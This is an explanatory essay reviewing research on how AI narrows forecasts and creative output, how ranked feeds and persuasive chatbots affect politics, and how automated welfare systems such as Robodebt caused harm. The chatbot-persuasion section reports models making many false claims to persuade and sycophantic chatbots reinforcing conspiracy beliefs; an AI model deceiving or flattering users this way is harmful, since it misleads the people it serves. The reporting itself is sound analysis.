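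*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares the forecasting errors of models with those of people. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models from around 2024 to estimate the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions on a forecasting site. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. By that measure, someone who always said 50% and someone who always said 40% would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome would account for all the variation in both. The 0.77 figure could therefore considerably overstate the overlap between the models.

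Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the site's forecasts did not detectably shift towards the models' answers beyond a general movement towards the truth. But the later forecasts came from as early as February 2023, when few forecasters can have relied on AI. The study also had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It is therefore weak evidence on whether people absorb the models' errors today.

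### Similar answers to open-ended requests

People who ask AI models for a slogan or a metaphor may all get much the same one, even though such requests have no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using a program that converts text into numbers representing its meaning and scores how similar two texts are, with identical texts scoring 1. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, depending on the pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

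In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that such scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a style, so they score as fairly similar even if their ideas differ. An answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief might score about 0.7. Scores above 0.8 were still two to three times as common among the original study's answers as among pairs with different ideas, so the answers do repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

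The critics also tested 15 newer models, and 81% of their time metaphors mentioned a river, down from 90% in the older models' answers that the critics re-examined. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which makes it an unusually strong example of models giving similar answers. People have also compared time to a river since ancient times, so a group of people might have chosen rivers nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting answers from people online, but abandoned the data because they suspected that language models had written most of it. As AI use spreads, researchers will find it harder to measure how varied people's ideas are without AI.

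Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. This comparison with people is better evidence of amplification than a high similarity score alone.

Rewording the request helps somewhat. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the most effective rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, cut the share of answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers the researchers could not classify. They did not reliably increase the number of different ideas. A company could add such an instruction automatically, but if every company added the same one, many of their users might still get the same images.

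### Better stories but less variety

People who use AI to develop ideas can easily miss the loss of variety when they see only their own ideas. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique among people who worked without AI, whereas 94% of the ideas developed with ChatGPT overlapped with someone else's. Nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In related research, each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, and the loss of variety appeared only when researchers compared ideas from different people.

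It is harder to establish how much AI has narrowed culture outside experiments. Youngblood and colleagues report that more than half of new books in 2025 involved AI assistance, and that plot elements recur far more often across AI-written stories than across human ones. But variety can also decline for reasons other than AI. They give the example of the game of Go, where the variety of opening moves peaked in the early 1980s and then declined as many small communities of players gave way to a few large ones. Programs stronger than any human disrupted the openings people played only modestly and briefly.

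*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) compared stories written by chains of six people with stories written by chains of six separate runs of GPT-4 Turbo. In each chain, one contributor planned the story, another wrote it, and the others reviewed and revised it twice. Readers who did not know who had written each story rated the AI stories as more creative, with an average of 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35 for the human ones. But the human stories were much more varied. Variety, measured as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt, was 0.53 for people and 0.19 for AI. Two separate AI chains produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

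Revision narrowed the gap slightly. From the first draft to the last, variety fell by 0.11 in the human chains and rose by 0.02 in the AI chains. The AI gain probably came mostly from rewording, since paraphrases made up 44% of the changes and contributions the researchers identified in those chains. People more often removed parts of the plot or changed them substantially. Some of the variety in the human drafts came from writers who had strayed from the prompt, so losing it was not always bad. One human draft ignored its prompt and described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned this into an AI system's first experience of being awake, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

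GPT-4 Turbo was an old model by then, and every AI chain for a given story began with the same instructions. Real users bring their own memories and ideas, which would make their stories more varied than the AI chains' stories. The experiment is most relevant to automated writing, where people supply at most a short prompt.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that produced a different ranking. The researchers arranged contributors in five-by-five grids, one with only people, one with only GPT-4o, and one with a mixture. In each of 25 rounds, each contributor picked a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. The AI-only stories again received the highest creativity ratings, but this time they were also more varied on average than the human-only ones (0.88 against 0.82).

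The likely reason is that every network began with the same story, about a man called John who thinks he has lost his key until he hears his cat playing with it. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while AI agents dropped them and wrote about dreams and the cosmos. Shiiku and colleagues measured variety by comparing the stories' words, so keeping the original characters made the human stories look alike. Li and colleagues gave people only a prompt and compared meaning rather than words. People may therefore be more varied than AI when they start something new but less varied when they build on something they share.

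The AI agents' advantage also shrank as they kept returning to similar themes. Variety fell by about 0.03 in the AI-only network and rose by 0.10 in the mixed one, which had the most varied stories by the end. Shiiku and colleagues think the mixture worked because people preserved parts of earlier stories while AI agents added new material. But each condition had 625 contributions, exactly enough for one network of 25 positions over 25 rounds, so every result comes from a single network. Readers also found the mixed network's stories no more creative than the human ones. Another experiment, which Youngblood and colleagues cite, makes the finding about variety more credible. People and models took turns within a chain, and these mixed groups outperformed both people alone and models alone, and retained more variation than models alone.

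The effect on variety also depends on which role a person takes. In a second study, Li and colleagues gave people one role in chains that were otherwise all AI. The final stories' variety was 0.40 when people revised the drafts, 0.36 when they wrote the plan, 0.28 when they wrote the first draft and 0.21 when they only reviewed the drafts. However, the stories that people revised had the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups. Li and colleagues recommend human planning as the best compromise, because much of the variety it added remained after the later AI stages and the ratings stayed close to those of the all-AI chains. People who only reviewed drafts had no reliable effect on variety, though reviewing is often the role left to people who work with AI, as when a programmer asks for code and then checks the result.

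## Social media feeds and persuasive chatbots

Critics worry that ranked social media feeds make people angrier and more hostile to their political opponents. These feeds do not make people's ideas alike in the way a shared chatbot can, because two users rarely see the same posts. The worry about chatbots is that whoever controls them could change many people's minds cheaply.

### Hostility before ranked feeds

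People spread angry and partisan material long before computers ranked it. Many nineteenth-century American newspapers openly supported a party, and talk radio and cable news drew partisan audiences before Facebook existed. On social media, emotional posts and attacks on the other party tend to attract more likes, replies and shares. But *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that attempts to replicate the finding about emotional posts have had mixed results. The earlier studies also did not account for whom people choose to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ranked.

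Researchers measure hostility between parties as affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year on a 100-point scale over the past four decades. Facebook did not exist for roughly the first half of that period, so ranked feeds cannot have started the trend, though they could be helping to sustain it.

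### How a feed ranks posts

The simplest feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. An engagement-ranked feed starts with the posts the user is most likely to react to. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts the probability that the user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results to get a score and sorts the posts by score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* describes this as the core of the formula Twitter published in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes a former Facebook data scientist who interpreted the weights to mean that a repost counts as much as two likes and a reply as much as 27 reposts.

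Suppose a user called Maya could see either of two posts. One explains the new bus routes in her town, and the other insults people who vote as she does. With weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 27 for a reply, the invented probabilities below give these scores:

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus routes | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.255 |
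| Insult | 4% | 2% | 3% | 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.85 |

If asked, Maya would say she wanted the first post and not the insult. The insult still goes to the top because she is more likely to reply to it, even if only to tell its author that he is wrong. If she does reply, the model learns from her reply and may estimate a 4% chance that she will reply to the next insult, which would raise that post's score to 1.12.

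This is another case of an institution pursuing a measure in place of its purpose. Platforms constantly record clicks and replies but seldom find out whether users were glad to have seen a post. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X, formerly Twitter, released new code in January 2026. xAI's *X algorithm* describes a ranking model built on the same technology as the company's chatbot Grok, but the system still predicts each user's reactions and combines them into a weighted score.

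### What ranking puts in front of people

What users see depends on the platform's private data as well as its published code, so Milli and colleagues collected real feeds from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They took the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed, then asked the person to rate them all in random order. The newest tweets serve as a baseline because they reflect the person's choice of accounts without the ranking.

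The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the baseline tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the baseline tweets varied). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and they left readers feeling somewhat worse about the other party. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the baseline tweets overall, but they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the baseline political tweets. So at least for politics, Twitter favored tweets that people would react to over tweets they said they wanted.

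Ranking feeds by what people say they want would not completely solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's stated preferences, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side dropped out. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common. A version that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side.

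A later audit suggests that X still amplified hostile content after it changed its name and owner. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,120 accounts run on X for 24 days around the November 2024 election. Language models with invented political profiles chose which posts each account liked and which other accounts it followed. The ranked feed showed these accounts more posts that were toxic, polarising or right-leaning than the chronological feed did, but not significantly more left-leaning posts. Real people may respond differently from AI agents, but the finding agrees with the earlier audit, which used real people.

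### Whether feeds change what people think

The largest experiments have mostly found no effect on attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, in a study of more than 20,000 people on each platform. The switch changed how much political content users saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but it did not detectably change their polarisation or political attitudes. Stray and colleagues list related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people less content from like-minded sources, and these found no effect on polarisation either.

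Switching off a ranked feed may not undo the effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, 25% of those moved to the ranked feed came to see the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who were moved also became more conservative in their views on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in either direction.

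The likely explanation is that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not switched. Anyone who had used the ranked feed for years would already be following such accounts and would keep seeing their posts after switching to the chronological feed. The Meta experiments tested only the switch from ranked to chronological, so they may have missed an effect that the ranked feed had already had. Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed for themselves react differently to new content.

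Neither switch changed affective polarisation, so the ranked feed seems to have moved people's opinions without making them dislike the other party more. The direction of the shift depended on the platform, because X's ranking favoured conservative posts. The experiment did not compare X with a partisan television channel, which might have shifted opinions just as much.

Changing the amount of hostility in a feed seems to affect polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved these posts up or down in the feeds for ten days without removing anything. Northeastern Global News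 reports that people who saw more of these posts became about two points cooler towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer became about two points warmer.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test of gentler rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. For six months around the same election, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to participants' feeds or, for a control group, left them unchanged. Among the 9,386 participants, the alternatives on average narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 points, about as much as that gap grows in two and a half years in the United States. Two of the rankings had a clear effect individually. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults, and the other added news from a politically balanced set of reliable outlets.

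This average effect only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes, so it would be weak evidence by itself. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes it more credible. The alternative feeds did not change support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, and users reported slightly worse experiences. People spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds a day more on X. A less divisive feed therefore doesn't have to reduce the time people spend on a platform, and AI that can read posts makes such a feed easier to build.

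### What experiments on individuals leave out

All of these experiments compare people who live in the same society. Suppose politicians and journalists learn that angry posts reach more people, and so write more of them. Suppose this makes everyone ten points more hostile, including people who never open a ranked feed, and seeing the ranked feed adds two more points. An experiment that switches off the ranking for a few thousand people would find an effect of two points, because the other ten would be present in both groups.

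The ten points are invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking for everyone would reduce polarisation by more than they measured, because people would share calmer posts and public figures would adapt. They also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These are good reasons to think the experiments underestimate the effect, but they do not show that the underestimate is large. In a 2018 experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, people who left Facebook became less polarised, but leaving also removed their friends' posts, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ranking.

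At least on Twitter and X, ranking exposes people to more hostile political content than they would see from the accounts they chose to follow. The evidence that it has made societies more polarised is much weaker.

### How chatbots compare with human persuaders

Unlike a feed, which can only select from what people have posted, a chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

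Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear, added less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Special training mattered more for small models. A second model, trained to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, selected the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting the leading companies' models would therefore not prevent others from building a persuasive chatbot.

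The human baseline comes from a later set of experiments, in which people discussed an issue by text without being told whether their partner was human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary people moved their partners' views by 4.7 points on the same kind of scale, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI models by about 13. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. The AI was still more persuasive than the 43 debaters who returned after practising against it and studying its replies.

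The debaters lost largely because the AI wrote much more, much faster. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters.

Some of the conditions favored the AI. The persuasion took place in text, whereas canvassers usually meet people face to face. The researchers had also disabled pasting, so nobody could use prepared answers as a campaign worker might. Persuaders and listeners were strangers, and a friend or family doctor might have done better. But campaigns do send voters huge numbers of text messages, and the AI has a real advantage over people in that medium.

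After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants had also agreed to a paid study, whereas few voters may be willing to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. One conversation is therefore unlikely to matter much, but nobody has measured the effect of weekly conversations.

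If rival campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots, their efforts might partly cancel out. The companies that supply the models would still have an advantage, since they could decide which positions the models argue for.

### More claims and more false ones

In the 2025 study, the best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was how many checkable factual claims it made. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. That version was also more persuasive but less accurate than one from August 2024.

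The falsehoods do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, developers could make persuasive chatbots more truthful without making them much less persuasive, though they would have little commercial reason to try if users did not notice the difference.

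Listeners in the 2026 experiments mostly did not notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People had this weakness before AI, and human persuaders also say false things. Some models were more accurate than the people they competed with, and others were far less accurate.

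The number of false claims is a clearer case of amplification than the percentage. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, so at 62% accuracy, nine or ten of them would be false. Figures from Hackenburg and colleagues imply that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, so even a debater who got every claim wrong would have made fewer false claims than the chatbot. Checking the chatbot's claims would also take a listener several times as much work.

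The number of claims the AI made probably doesn't fully explain its success, however. The slowed-down AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but did no better.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability to produce relevant facts quickly can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

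Boissin, Costello and colleagues found in 2025 that such conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human expert. This suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines, and that a well-informed person might do as well, though the 2024 study did not compare the chatbot with human debunkers. But few believers know someone with the relevant facts and the patience to go through them. For most, the realistic alternative is an argument with a relative or no argument at all, and AI probably improves on both.

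Language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories, according to a 2026 paper by Costello and others that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Whether a chatbot reduces false beliefs therefore depends on how its operator has instructed it. It also depends on who starts the conversation. In the 2024 study, researchers arranged for believers to talk to a model that would disagree with them, but a believer at home can choose a different chatbot or ask a sycophantic one for more evidence that the theory is true.

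## Automated welfare decisions

People who live on a state benefit have to deal with the agency that pays it, whereas they can close a chatbot they distrust. The agency knows them mainly through records, such as an address, a benefit category and an income figure. Large governments cannot work without such records, but their use caused serious harm long before computers.

### Harvests that existed only on paper

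The political scientist James Scott described how states make society "legible", reducing people and land to standard categories and statistics that officials can read from a distance. A state can tax or help a legible population more easily, but its officials see only what the categories record. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, two of the four researchers behind the social technology argument, build on this idea in a 2026 essay on AI and bureaucracy for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

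The problem gets worse when superiors judge subordinates by the same figures. In Maoist China, provincial statistics systematically exaggerated harvests, and the central authorities took crops based on those figures. Farrell and Shalizi cite an estimate that more than 30 million people starved to death. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain and the state takes 30% of whatever the village reports. An honest report leaves the villagers 70 tonnes. If local officials report 200 tonnes, the state takes 60 and leaves 40. The officials look successful, and the people who know the true figure cannot safely tell Beijing.

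The incentive persisted after Mao, when senior Chinese officials rewarded provincial leaders for economic growth and the provinces learned to manipulate the growth figures. Some local officials also used force to stop people taking complaints to the central Party.

So at their worst, institutions without automation have done far more harm than any automated benefits system. A fairer test is whether automation makes things worse in a country with courts, elections and a free press, and Australia is a well-documented case.

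### How Robodebt turned an annual total into a debt

Under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services told hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019 that they had been overpaid benefits and had to repay the excess. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview.

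The law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. Recipients declared this income every fortnight, but employers had to report only a yearly total to the tax office. The department compared the two sets of records and asked recipients to explain any differences. If a recipient did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the period and recalculated the benefit.

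Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. Under invented but typical rules, she can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She earns nothing while on the benefit, so she declares no income and correctly receives the full $500 a fortnight.

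Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts*, a court document, sets out how the scheme would treat her. It multiplies her annual income by the share of the year she spent on benefits, which gives $13,000. Spread over 13 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, and the calculation continues:

benefit due = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 a fortnight

alleged debt = 13 × (500 − 50) = $5,850

With the 10% penalty that the scheme often added, she would owe $6,435, although she had reported everything correctly.

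Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then received a student benefit. The department said she owed $2,754 and took her tax refund. After she went to court, it recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019).

Averaging did not always create a false debt. Under the same invented rules, someone who earned $200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose $50 of benefit every second fortnight, but their average is $100, so they would lose nothing. Large debts arose when people earned too much in some fortnights to get any benefit. Extra pay in those fortnights could not reduce their benefit further, but averaging moved some of it into fortnights when they had no work, and there it could reduce their benefit.

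Few recipients had the steady income that the method assumed. In an article on Austaxpolicy, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford describes data he analysed for the Commission. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. An annual total leaves out how income varied within the year, and that variation determined how much benefit people should get.

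The government had expected savings of $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, most of it from this scheme. In 2020 it agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel $1.751 billion in debts. In *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee counted slightly differently, finding that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) put the cost to the government at $565 million. After several class actions, that cost has risen to more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

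### Why the warnings failed

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015, the proposal to the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, stated that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, a version for the Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way payments were calculated would not change.

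The staff who would have to run the system had little chance to object. *Data matching*, part of an Australian Senate inquiry, quotes one as saying that the compliance team "could have pointed out many problems" if anyone had consulted it.

By January 2017 the errors were public knowledge. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had written to a minister explaining why averaging produced wrong debts, and the press had reported many cases, including a young man's suicide. Ministers responded by attacking critics. When a recipient named Andie Fox criticised the scheme in an article, one minister gave details of her benefit history to a newspaper. The police found no breach of the law, but a welfare group told the Senate inquiry that a woman with a false debt would not let it describe her case, even anonymously.

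The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have stopped the scheme but instead protected it. As acting ombudsman, Glenn (2017) wrote in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the debts were accurate given the information available to the department. The Commission found that officials had shown him a new legal opinion that supported averaging but cited no statute or case. When he pressed them, they also handed over the 2014 advice, with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. Ministers then used his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

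Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, because averaging their income could not prove that they owed anything. The department reconsidered those individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the department could ignore them more easily. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the practice was unlawful, but its advice remained a draft.

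Two court cases ended the scheme. The department wiped the first woman's debt in the hope of ending her case. Victoria Legal Aid reports that in the second case, Amato's, the government conceded in November 2019 that averaging, the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful. This was almost three years after the errors became public. Several correction mechanisms had detected the mistake, but none could make the department stop before the court cases.

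### What the computer contributed

Robodebt used simple fixed rules and no machine learning. In the press release *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, an Australian AI research centre, blames human decisions that automation applied on a large scale. The centre has an interest in defending AI, but its description is fair, and staff also applied the same method by hand.

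Glenn reports that before 2015 the department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious. If necessary, staff asked employers when they had paid the money. From July 2015, while the online system was in development, staff applied the new procedure manually to 100,000 cases. The department planned 783,000 for 2016–17, when the online system was running. The new procedure was therefore associated with a fivefold increase in cases, and the software was supposed to allow a further, almost eightfold increase. The procedure produced the false debts, and the software let the department send out many more of them.

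The software also made it harder to reach anyone who might notice a mistake. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. The software had ordinary bugs too, and could count the same wages twice if an employer appeared under two slightly different names.

Under the old manual process, a discrepancy started an investigation, but under the new scheme it produced a debt unless the recipient disproved it. Officials defended the scheme by saying that about 20% of the people who received a first letter could show that they owed nothing, which was similar to the rate under the manual process (25.5% in 2009–10). This was true but irrelevant to the change in who had to prove their case. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact at all. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had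 been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The failure was larger, faster and harder for individuals to correct than it would have been without automation. But people, not the software, decided to ignore the law, to put the burden of proof on recipients and to mislead the ombudsman.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated large numbers of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often thousands of euros at a time. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the machine-learning model that helped the tax authority choose whom to check.

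Developers trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and produced a risk score from 0 to 1. Each month, officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. They could withhold payment and ask for documents, but they could not see why an application had scored highly. An official who knows only that a family has a high risk score may well start out suspicious, and cannot tell whether the score was based on a poor reason.

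One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The regulator confirmed that the model used it from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority said the model had used it since 2013. Not being a citizen raised an applicant's score, but never enough to produce a high score alone. The tax authority dropped the indicator because it no longer improved the model's predictions. The regulator concluded that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

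A model of this kind can reproduce officials' earlier suspicions. If officials had checked foreign parents more often, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes, and the training examples would have made foreign parents look more error-prone than they were. The regulator did not establish that this happened, but the same mechanism led a network trained on people's slightly skewed answers to label too many faces as sad.

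The consequences for selected families depended on the law and on officials. Until 2019, officials and the highest administrative court read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs lost the whole year's benefit. A family that received €8,000 and could not prove it had paid €200 of its own €2,000 share might have to repay all €8,000. The model was meant to detect incorrect applications, not fraud, but under this rule an honest mistake could be ruinous. In December 2020 the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") criticised ministers, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month.

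Officials also discriminated without using the model. In two fraud investigations, they requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. An advisory committee found that the tax authority had deliberately crossed the limits of proper enforcement. In 2017 the authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, and took almost two years to correct that statement.

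The model probably caused less than half of the harm. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected 1,200 a year, while the scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. The true number may have been higher, because the tax authority also said it checked almost every application scoring above 0.8. Officials used the scores in some other fraud investigations as well. Even so, the model's mistakes would have been much less harmful under a proportionate repayment rule, and making the model fairer would not have changed the rule.

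### What language models change

An LLM can take over work that neither of these systems could do, such as reading a claimant's letter and writing a reply. Farrell and Shalizi discuss documented uses of LLMs in government, but none of them are benefit decisions. In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting project DOGE used LLMs and AI agents for various open-ended tasks, often very badly. In 2026 a senior US defence official wanted Pentagon employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. For now, expectations about LLMs in benefits offices are based largely on how earlier systems behaved.

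Robodebt suggests a good use for LLMs. The department had left most discrepancies alone because it could not afford to investigate 300,000 a year properly, and averaging was a cheap substitute. An LLM that read payslips and wrote to employers might have made proper investigation affordable. But the expense had also protected people, because the department had a reason to ignore small discrepancies from years ago when each case took up an official's time. If a decision costs a few cents, even a $30 debt is worth pursuing, and a government that thinks of claimants as cheats may pursue every debt.

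Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had arrived at the debt, so people struggled to challenge it. LLMs could also write the missing explanations, which would help if they clearly described the actual calculation. But LLMs are extremely good at organisational boilerplate, as Farrell and Shalizi point out, and can write a plausible justification for almost anything. People may be less likely to appeal a wrong decision that comes with a fluent explanation than one that comes with none.

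Officials can already get a convenient justification from a person, as the 2017 legal opinion shows. But lawyers in the same department had given unwelcome advice a little over two years earlier, which stayed on file and later embarrassed the government. An LLM's answer can vary with the wording of the question, so an official could keep rephrasing the question until the answer was favourable. Unless the agency recorded every attempt, nobody else would know about the unfavourable answers.

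Some supporters of AI in government welcome having fewer people who might object. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that a leader's orders lose some fidelity at each level of an organisation, while AI agents would obey in unison. Farrell and Shalizi reply that junior officials often know about circumstances their leaders do not, so bending an order can improve the result.

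Robodebt only partly supports this reply. The compliance staff did understand the problems, but nobody in charge asked them, and other officials worked hard to keep the scheme going. The department's continued need for people did slow it down. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, which helped convince the government that the scheme would never make the promised savings. An LLM that handled those enquiries smoothly would have removed one of the few practical reasons to reconsider.

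Leaders may not gain as much control as Ball expects. If Beijing used LLM-written reports to assess its provinces, provincial officials could have staff fill the files with documents that would produce a favourable summary. A false harvest figure might then come with hundreds of pages of consistent paperwork. Developers have also trained Chinese models to avoid direct answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a model that avoids awkward subjects could leave out contradictions that would have alerted a careful reader. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively bet that bureaucracies with LLMs will be harder to control than either critics or supporters expect.

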